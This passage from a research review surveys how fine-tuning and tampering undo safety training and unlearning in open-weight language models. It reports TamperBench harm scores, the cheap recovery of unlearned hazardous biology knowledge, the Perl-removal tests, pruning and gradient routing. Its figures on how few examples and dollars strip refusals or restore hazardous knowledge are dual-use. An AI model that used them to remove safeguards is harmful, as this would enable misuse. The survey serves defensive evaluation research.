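| Year | Model | Harmless training material | Before | After |
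|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions, two sets | 5.5% and 4.5% | 31.8% and 23.9% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions, same two sets | 0.3% and 0.6% | 16.1% and 12.1% |
| 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instructions about images | 0% | 18.8% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
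| 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B | The same three tasks | 1.8% | 2.0% to 2.9% |

The damage is smaller than after deliberate retraining and depends heavily on the model and the task. Fine-tuning on the same material made Llama 2 many times more likely to answer harmfully but hardly changed Gemma. In the 2023 experiments, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most, so a short safety check on other subjects could miss the change.

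Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes. The model may forget part of its safety training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the harmless material reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers only from 31.8% to 19.7%, compared with 5.5% originally. Protecting the first few tokens worked better in the 2024 experiments. It kept Llama 2's harmful answers at 3.2% or less on all three tasks, with little loss of performance on two of them and a somewhat larger loss in mathematics.

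Accidental loss of safety training matters little to someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model, because they can deliberately undo that training with little fine-tuning. The accidental loss matters more to a company that adapts a model for, say, a school tutoring service and assumes that the original developer's safety tests still apply.

### TamperBench

The early studies each tried a few ways of retraining a few models. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly, comparing 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to keep refusing under attack. Every model was exposed to nine threats: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one method that altered the model's internal activity without changing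 its weights.

A model that withstands fine-tuning with one combination of training settings may fail with another, so Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 combinations for each pairing of model and threat. They kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, by more than 10% of its original value.

The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests whose answers a language model grades. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most damaging threat, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful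 examples and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86.

These are scores after retraining, and some models had little safety training to lose. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering. Developers' usual post-training also had no consistent effect. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up somewhat less harmful than their base versions, while the post-trained Llama 3 models ended up somewhat more harmful, apparently because they followed instructions better, which improved their harmful answers.

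Most of the hardened models did no better than the ordinary one. TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training, did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before retraining, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weakened attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data, so tamper-resistance training may hinder careless or accidental retraining more than a determined attack.

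TamperBench measures how much harm retraining can produce, not the lowest cost of producing it. Its search does suggest how much failed attempts might add to that cost. At the price reported in *Badllama 3*, 40 runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost less than $20, not counting the tests after each run. Scores at the end of training also don't show when a safeguard failed, which matters because one that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails at 50. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore tests models every 100 steps, though it studies hazardous knowledge and not refusal.

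### Complying and complying competently

A model that has stopped refusing may still be of little help. Retraining can damage its other abilities, and a search that rewards only harmful-looking answers may favor models with such damage. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the version of Qwen3-8B with the most harmful-looking answers scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 10%. They doubt that such a model would be much use to an attacker.

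A low harm score can also mislead, because it may reflect weak answers rather than strong safeguards. After malicious retraining, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, at 12% and 10%, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. A high StrongREJECT score can mislead too, since an answer can be specific and convincing without being correct.

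A model can lose its refusals without losing much ability. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen and colleagues retrained scored 63% on MMLU, up from 62%, and also gained one point on a test of everyday reasoning. Once the refusals are gone, the model's usefulness to an attacker depends mainly on the knowledge it already had and what further training can add.

For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security, which goes well beyond removing refusals. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. That result is reassuring only about gpt-oss. Hossain and colleagues note that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, so the same few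 dollars of fine-tuning will release more ability with each new generation.

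## How little fine-tuning undoes unlearning?

Fine-tuning on ten samples of general biology text restored about nine tenths of the biology score that RMU had removed from Zephyr-7B. In four studies published in the year after RMU's first results appeared in early 2024, researchers trained unlearned models a little further and found that most of the knowledge returned. Until then, developers had hoped unlearning would be much harder to reverse than safety training because it targets the knowledge itself, and RMU's first results had made that seem reasonable.

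If a model recovers forgotten facts after fine-tuning on text that contains them, that is weak evidence that it had retained them, because it may simply have learned them again. Researchers have therefore retrained models on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest, or retrained them on related material from outside the forget set or on unrelated text.

### Retraining on part of the forget set

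In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that retraining can bring back an unlearned detail even when the retraining text leaves it out. They worked with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, and used gradient ascent to make a small model, Phi-1.5, forget ten of the authors. The original model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of them, but after unlearning it answered "Tensor Law". Hu and colleagues then retrained it on questions and answers that never mentioned the title, and it again answered *Le Petit Sultan*, an invented title it could not have learned from that text.

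In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to give substitute answers about the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on passages that didn't contain the name Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, the unlearned model output "Emily" and the retrained model output "Hermione Granger". This result is less telling because the name surely appeared many times in Llama 2's pretraining data, outside the texts used for unlearning.

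In both experiments, the missing name or title returned in more than 70% of tests after light unlearning, and less often after heavier unlearning. The success rate for book titles fell when retraining continued past 40 steps.

Text about an author's other books might still hold some clue to the missing title. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ruled this out by choosing facts that nobody could work out from one another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and a list of other events with their years doesn't help anyone decide between 1948 and 1949. Their definition of successful removal is

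I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, even someone who could read the weights perfectly would have to guess between 1948 and 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrained it on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. The original model got the same retraining, which allowed for any general benefit of practising the question format:

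recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The unlearned facts were dates of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and a selection of WMDP questions. Whenever unlearning left other knowledge largely intact, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

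The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, that rate would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have kept about 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived, and the facts often came back after unlearning harsh enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

Facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning were harder to recover after two of the three methods. Deeb and Roger taught it random birth years for made-up people, then applied the same three methods. RMU again failed, but the recovery rate for the other two was below 35%, little better than guessing. For comparison, they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and it reached at most 31.2%. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them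 easier to erase. If so, tests built on invented facts, including TOFU, can overstate how well an unlearning method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

To check that retraining can expose hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain them. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those years to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The method could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different way, so failing to recover facts doesn't prove they were removed. It also works only for separate facts, not for a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent pieces.

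### Retraining on related material

Someone trying to restore a dangerous capability may not have the forget set, but can easily find general text on related subjects. Hu and colleagues retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on general material related to WMDP, after checking that it did not directly answer any test question. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without showing the four options, and a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods had lowered the score to 1.0–1.7, and retraining raised it to 5.1–5.2. However, the grader judged how well each answer addressed the question, which is a less demanding test than having an expert check whether the answer was right.

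They got a similar result with memorised text. After a model had unlearned an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, fine-tuning it on general facts about the main characters was enough to make it reproduce much more of the original wording.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) directly compares unlearning with safety training, using three versions of Zephyr-7B. One went through RMU and another through negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. The third was trained only to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. The table gives their scores on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

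| Method | Before retraining | After 10 examples of related text | After 5 examples from the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% |
| Safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning on the ten related examples removed 92% of RMU's effect, 80% of safety training's and 66% of NPO's. RMU, the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, was therefore easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. NPO held up best, but 1,000 related examples restored the full score for all three methods. The retraining hardly changed the models' MMLU scores.

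Łucki and colleagues also recovered the knowledge without any retraining. They altered the RMU model's internal activity while it was answering, without changing its weights, and it scored 64.7%. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights. They also improved the kind of prompt search that had failed against RMU earlier in 2024, and found a prefix that raised the score to 53.9%.

### Retraining on unrelated material

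Łucki and colleagues call their ten examples unrelated to the hazardous knowledge because the two sets of documents don't overlap, but general biology is still close to hazardous biology. In a small 2026 study published on an online forum, a researcher retrained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on problems from a more distant subject, school mathematics. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

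| Unlearning method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU, modified to resist fine-tuning | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO, modified to resist fine-tuning | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

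Mathematics problems contain no biology, so the RMU model's recovery after retraining on them shows that RMU had only lightly suppressed the knowledge. The gradient-difference result is weaker evidence, because unlearning had left that model little better than guessing on any subject, and the retraining seems to have improved it in general. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may not reflect knowledge.

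How quickly knowledge returns depends on the retraining data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared retraining on the forget set, on the retain set and on unrelated text. The forget set needed the fewest examples to bring a model close to its original performance. The other two also worked, but more slowly.

### Eight unlearning methods under the same tests

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved copies at different stages. Including one model released by other researchers, they had 65 unlearned models. They tried to restore the biology knowledge in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. The table shows the best version from six of the eight unlearning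 methods, with the highest WMDP biology score that either approach achieved. The last column gives scores out of 10 on a general test of written answers.

| Method | Before | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
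| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, undoing even the leading unlearning methods in 16 steps or fewer. Some of it used text from the forget set, so the models may have learned a little new material as well as recovering what they had lost. Before the attacks, representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness. Prompts recovered little of the model's lost score, but tampering with its weights recovered nearly all of it. Tests that change only the prompt are therefore weak evidence of how well an open-weight model will resist tampering.

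TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, was the only method whose model stayed below 57%. But it also left the model barely able to write fluent text, which few users would accept.

### Removing Perl from an 8-billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, published tests of whether current methods could remove a capability from an open-weight model selectively and durably. They set two conditions for a successful removal:

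damage(θ) ≤ ε

max over a and f of score_f(round(a(θ))) ≤ τ

θ is the edited model. The first condition allows at most a small loss, ε, in the skills the model should keep. In the second, a is any retraining or other tampering within a fixed budget, f is any format for the test questions, and "round" converts the result to the number format in which people will run the model. The removal passes only if the unwanted capability stays at or below τ under the worst combination of these. The recovery cost is the smallest budget at which the removal fails.

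They tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl programs, which they tested by running the programs it wrote. A removal had to cut Perl performance by about half while lowering performance in each of two related languages, Python and Bash, by less than 10 percentage points. They applied the unlearning method RMU to different numbers of the model's 36 layers, with five runs for each number.

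Editing a single layer met these conditions in all five runs, but editing more layers met them in at most two of five, because performance tended to collapse suddenly. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model solved dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. When Proud and Fram tried to stop such runs at the right moment, the edits had often already damaged performance on Bash.

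All five models with clean edits then regained at least half of their lost performance after fine-tuning on 8 examples. For instance, a model that had dropped from solving 94% of the problems to 41% would recover to at least 68%. Nobody has a version of Qwen3-8B that never saw Perl, so it is unknown how many more examples learning Perl from scratch would take. But eight examples are very few for learning a programming language, even for a model that knows others, and the unlearned models' failed programs were still recognisably Perl. The removal failed even though Proud and Fram had picked the layer with hindsight, which would normally favour the removal.

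Question format matters too, as it did for the geography facts that an RMU model could still confirm in yes-or-no form. Proud and Fram also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, and both refused every one. They then had a much smaller model propose a list of answers to each question and asked the refusing models whether each answer was right. When the true answer was on the list, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. But over all 159 questions, the small model's own most frequent answer was right slightly more often than the refusing models' picks, so an outsider would have gained nothing by asking them. A model that can recognise an answer but can't produce it might be more useful with harder facts.

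The formula includes rounding because rounding can hide a successful recovery, as it did in the gentlest Perl runs. Saving a model in the usual 16-bit format can erase any change smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of a weight's value. In a small test on Harry Potter facts, this rounding erased 90% of the regained score.

Rounding can also undo part of the removal itself. In early runs with two other unlearning methods, the drop in the model's tendency to write correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the versions in training. A developer who tested only the version in training could publish a model that kept much more of the skill than the developer measured. This evidence is weaker, because a follow-up across four methods was inconclusive and the saved copies also ran with less precise arithmetic.

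### Shared topic or shared sentence form

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless text restores unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggested that relearning one fact helps restore related ones. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on lists of English first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on lists that ended at "Anthony". After 17 retraining steps, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had occurred seven times, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the association between them.

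*BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for relearning, extends the argument to real subjects. It sorts retraining texts by how closely their topic matches the forgotten material and concludes that texts on closer topics restore more of that material.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that sentence form matters more than topic. They point out that *BLUR* measured recovery after one pass through each text, so models retrained on longer texts received more updates. When they gave every text the same number of updates and recorded the best score at any point, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the unlearned knowledge about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

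They measured the resemblance between two sentences as

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

Each edit adds, deletes or replaces a single character to turn one sentence into the other. "Cat" becomes "cart" with one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

Yoon and colleagues then made a model unlearn the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. They retrained one copy on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another on questions asking for the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. When the model had unlearned the names through 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set recovered none of them, even though they appeared in the questions. Retraining on the second set, which was worded more like the forgotten questions,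 recovered the names within a few updates.

The reason seems to be that unlearning mainly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and affected the names much less. Once retraining made the phrase likely again, the model went on to produce the name. Safety training has much the same weakness, because it works mostly on the opening words of an answer. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back. But the model had learned these facts in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts are easier to erase.

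Sentence form is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the *BLUR* tests, the average similarity between retraining texts and forgotten material stayed between 0.18 and 0.23, so wording can explain little of the difference in recovery. In the experiment with first names, lists of women's names had the same form as the forgotten lists but restored the pair in only 20% of tests. English text ending in "Anthony" restored it every time, but Japanese text with the same ending did so in 9% of tests, no better than gibberish.

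Two theoretical papers also allow that the topic of the fine-tuning text could matter. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". A triple has no wording to vary, so the paper looks for the cause of a forgotten fact's return in its overlap with neighbouring facts. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives conditions under which text on a related topic would make forgotten answers more likely, but its mathematics covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning.

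The two sides may be describing the same process. Yoon and colleagues found that training on the similarly worded questions changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have. Any text with that effect should revive the knowledge, whether it shares the forgotten questions' wording, topic or both. So if a company fine-tunes models on its customers' data, screening that data by topic is not enough.

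### Forgetting that retraining did not reverse

Some unlearning resists retraining. Xu and colleagues classify outcomes by whether retraining restores the forgotten material and whether the unlearning also damaged what the model should have kept. They made Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly retrained it on no more text than it had unlearned. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

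| Unlearning | Retraining text | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 100 rounds, small updates | Forget set | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, 100 rounds, updates ten times as large | Forget set | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Selected weights only | Part of the retain set | 37.8% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
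| Selected weights only | Unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

The model in the first row looked ruined after unlearning but recovered completely. The second-row model never recovered, but it had also lost all its other capabilities, so it would be of no use to a developer. Single rounds of unlearning did little harm and were easy to reverse.

A developer would want the outcome in the last two rows, where the model lost much of the forget set and little else, and retraining brought back only a small part. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to say "seemingly", because they retrained these models only on the retain set or on unrelated text, which work more slowly than the forget set. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance, and someone determined to recover a capability would look for similar text.

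The models' activations give another reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues calculated how far unlearning had moved the activations on the forget set from their original positions. The average distance was about 133 for the permanently ruined model and about 12 for a gradient-ascent model that recovered fully. It was also about 12 for the model in the third row, which by this measure looks more like a model that could recover. The methods differ too much for the comparison to be conclusive, and the distance for the model in the last row was larger, at 26.

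The full recoveries also call for some caution, because several models scored higher on the forget set after retraining on it than the original model had, reaching up to 83.8%. They must have learned something new from the text, and without a reference model that had never been trained on it, we can't tell how much of the rest was relearning.

### How multiple-choice scores mislead

Much of the evidence for recovery consists of multiple-choice scores, which usually record only the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the forum study, the researcher altered the internal activity of two unlearned models without retraining them, and also read their explanations for a sample of questions that they now got right. In the RMU model, only 40% of the explanations supported the correct answer, 23% did not support it, and 37% were incoherent or contradicted it. In the version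 of RMU modified to resist fine-tuning, 47% supported the correct answer.

A higher score can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. But the unlearned models also gave poor explanations for questions they had answered correctly all along. Only 60 to 63% of those explanations supported the answer, while the original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time. Much of the incoherence was therefore lasting damage from the unlearning and had little to do with whether the knowledge had returned. The samples were small. An even smaller check after the retraining on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which model had written each answer.

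Hu and colleagues found a similar split. Retraining quickly restored an RMU model's multiple-choice score, but they could not get the model to complete sentences from the forgotten material. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so their high recovery rates show that the facts were still in the weights, but not that the model could use them when writing freely.

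Other results don't depend on this format. The model that had forgotten *Le Petit Sultan* had to produce the title itself, and Hu and colleagues' models had to write their answers to the WMDP questions. The Perl experiment is the hardest to dismiss, because the retrained models had to write programs that ran and passed their tests.

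## Does a pruned network relearn what was cut out?

Small language models have regained most of the performance they lost to pruning after a short round of retraining, even though pruning deletes weights instead of adjusting them as unlearning does. The remaining neurons take on the functions of the deleted ones. A pruned capability is much harder to relearn if the developer confines it to a few removable parts while the model is first learning it.

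### Cutting out place names

Each activation in a layer comes from one unit, called a neuron. Some neurons respond strongly to a certain kind of word, such as place names. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted such neurons from small models and then retrained the models.

They began by fine-tuning DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, to find the names of people, places, organisations and other things in news text. They did the same with DistilGPT2, which has 82 million, and with GPT-2. They then ranked all the neurons by their link to place names:

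link = |average activation on place names − average activation on other words|

A neuron that averages 2.0 on place names and 0.3 on other words scores 1.7, while one with equal averages scores zero, however active it is. Lo and colleagues silenced the neurons in the top half of the ranking by setting their weights to zero. They then retrained each model on the original task and tested it every two epochs (passes through the data).

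The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the real names that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the last column, Lo and colleagues deleted half of the neurons at random, as a control.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | DistilGPT2, random neurons |
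|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT could hardly do the task after pruning, but in two epochs it regained 98% of the score it had lost across all four kinds of name. On place names alone, pruning had lowered F1 by 95%.

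DistilGPT2 passed its original score within two epochs after losing its place-name neurons, but needed eight after losing random ones. Lo and colleagues conclude that rapid recovery is specific to the removal of neurons that represent a concept. The comparison is weak, because random pruning did more than four times as much damage, and the randomly pruned model's score rose more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). It is also odd that removing the place-name neurons did less harm. The ranking used to pick them may have missed much of what DistilGPT2 relied on for this task.

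Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining to see where the concept had moved. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons strongly linked to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. The concept shifted similarly towards earlier layers in DistilGPT2, and in GPT-2 it ended up spread fairly evenly across layers.

The neurons that relearned the concept had often responded to related words before. One neuron in DistilBERT had originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its top five included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as to two of its original words, "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were already primed to relearn the concept, but they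 caution that the link between a neuron's earlier meaning and its relearning is loose. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had picked up place names.

The experiment shows that pruned models can recover, but not that they recover faster than they would learn for the first time. Lo and colleagues had originally taught the models this task in three epochs, and retraining took two, only one fewer. They could have compared the pruned DistilBERT with an equally pruned one that had never learned to label names, but they did not train one. DistilGPT2 ended well above its original score, so it had probably not finished learning the task when they pruned it. They also retrained the models on the original data, which someone trying to restore a dangerous capability may not have, and the models were tiny by current standards.

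### Choosing neurons that matter for little else

Lo and colleagues ranked neurons by their link to one concept, whatever else those neurons did. Someone who wants to remove a skill and keep the rest of the model has to consider both. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron by comparing its activity on the forget set and the retain set:

score = average size of activation on the forget set / (average size of activation on the retain set + ε)

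The constant ε prevents division by zero. A high score means that a neuron is active when the model uses the unwanted skill and mostly inactive otherwise. Pochinkov and Schoots delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculate the scores and repeat, because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones even without retraining.

Researchers tried to remove programming ability from OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. In the version with 6.7 billion parameters, reducing accuracy on computer code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on other text by 5%. Reducing it by about 80% lowered accuracy on other text by 20%, which few developers would accept. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. A narrow category was much easier to separate in an image classifier, where accuracy on pictures of rockets fell from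 93.9% to zero while accuracy on the other classes barely changed.

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that deleting neurons was more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They did not test this by retraining their pruned language models because of the cost, so their results don't show whether the programming ability was gone or, like the biology knowledge after RMU, easy to restore.

The side effects arise partly because a neuron can contribute to several skills. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found that two neurons in a small Gemma model that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers, so deleting them to remove programming could harm arithmetic. The paper's most selective alternative leaves the neurons in place, monitors their activity and blocks the answer when that activity resembles the pattern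 for the unwanted skill. This works only while the monitor is running, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the monitor.

### Why spread-out skills survive pruning

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies how to turn a large general model into a small specialised one by keeping one skill and discarding the rest.

Michaud and colleagues started with tiny networks that each learned two separate groups of puzzles about strings of ones and zeros, such as whether certain positions held an odd or even number of ones. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on a puzzle from one group, then deleted the neurons with the least effect. They then trained the network for another 1,000 steps, too few to learn such a puzzle from scratch, so any skill that returned must have partly survived the pruning.

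The skill that was meant to be kept came back, but part of the unwanted skill could often return too. The result depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. In some networks the two skills overlapped so little that pruning removed the unwanted one permanently.

Their experiment with a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, shows that the choice of which neurons to prune can matter little once the model is retrained. They pruned the model to keep its ability to predict Python code, then retrained it on Python. In one comparison, they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The model that lost the parts that seemed least important for Python matched the original's loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps. A model that lost randomly chosen parts started with a higher loss but had reached 1.301 by the same step.

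Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their ranking could find. Proud and Fram's targeted edits, which did no better than random ones, support this conclusion. Pruning and retraining Llama took much less data than training a new network of the same size to the same loss, so the surviving parts still held much useful structure. Some of that structure was surely general knowledge of language rather than of Python. Michaud and colleagues did not test the skills they were trying to discard from Llama, so this experiment measures the recovery of a skill they meant to keep.

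Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to a skill, and a developer uses a ranking to find 60 of them. Deleting these may ruin the model's output, because the later layers were trained on a stronger signal. But the other 40 still carry the information, and retraining only has to increase the later layers' weights on them. The developer could keep pruning until all 100 were gone, but that would damage other skills that use many of the same neurons. Developers therefore tend to stop pruning while enough of the unwanted skill remains to speed up relearning.

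Michaud and colleagues got a clearer result in the puzzle networks when they changed the weights before pruning. They trained the networks further on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless that skill needed them. Afterwards, they could not recover the discarded skill, however much or little they pruned. In Llama, the same kind of penalty made pruning less harmful, but they didn't test whether it made other skills harder to recover.

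### Gradient routing

A developer can decide in advance where a model will store its knowledge of a subject, instead of searching the finished model for the right neurons. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each piece of training text can update.

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. The program traces the prediction error backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which determines how each weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask at chosen points on the way back. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through and a mask of 0 blocks it, so the example can't change the weights behind the block by that route. The mask affects only these changes, and the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

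To remove a capability this way, Cloud and colleagues follow three steps:

1. They add new neurons, with random weights, to certain layers of an untrained model.
2. They train the model on all the data. On chosen tokens from the forget set, they sharply reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair any damage.

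The method can capture more than the text that the developer labels. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and confined what it learned from the word "California" to a single channel. The words most closely tied to that channel then included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not applied the mask to those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of a network specialises in a subject, the network tends to learn related material there too. This matters because no filter or labelling program will find every document on a dangerous subject.

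### Recovery after selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking and measured how much retraining it takes to undo the removal. They reserve a small part of each layer for the forget set. Text labelled as forget material changes only these reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. The remaining text, which may include unlabelled forget material, trains the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

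Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on all the articles. For comparison, they did the same with a model unlearned with RMU and two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

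| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak data filtering | 325 | 85 million |
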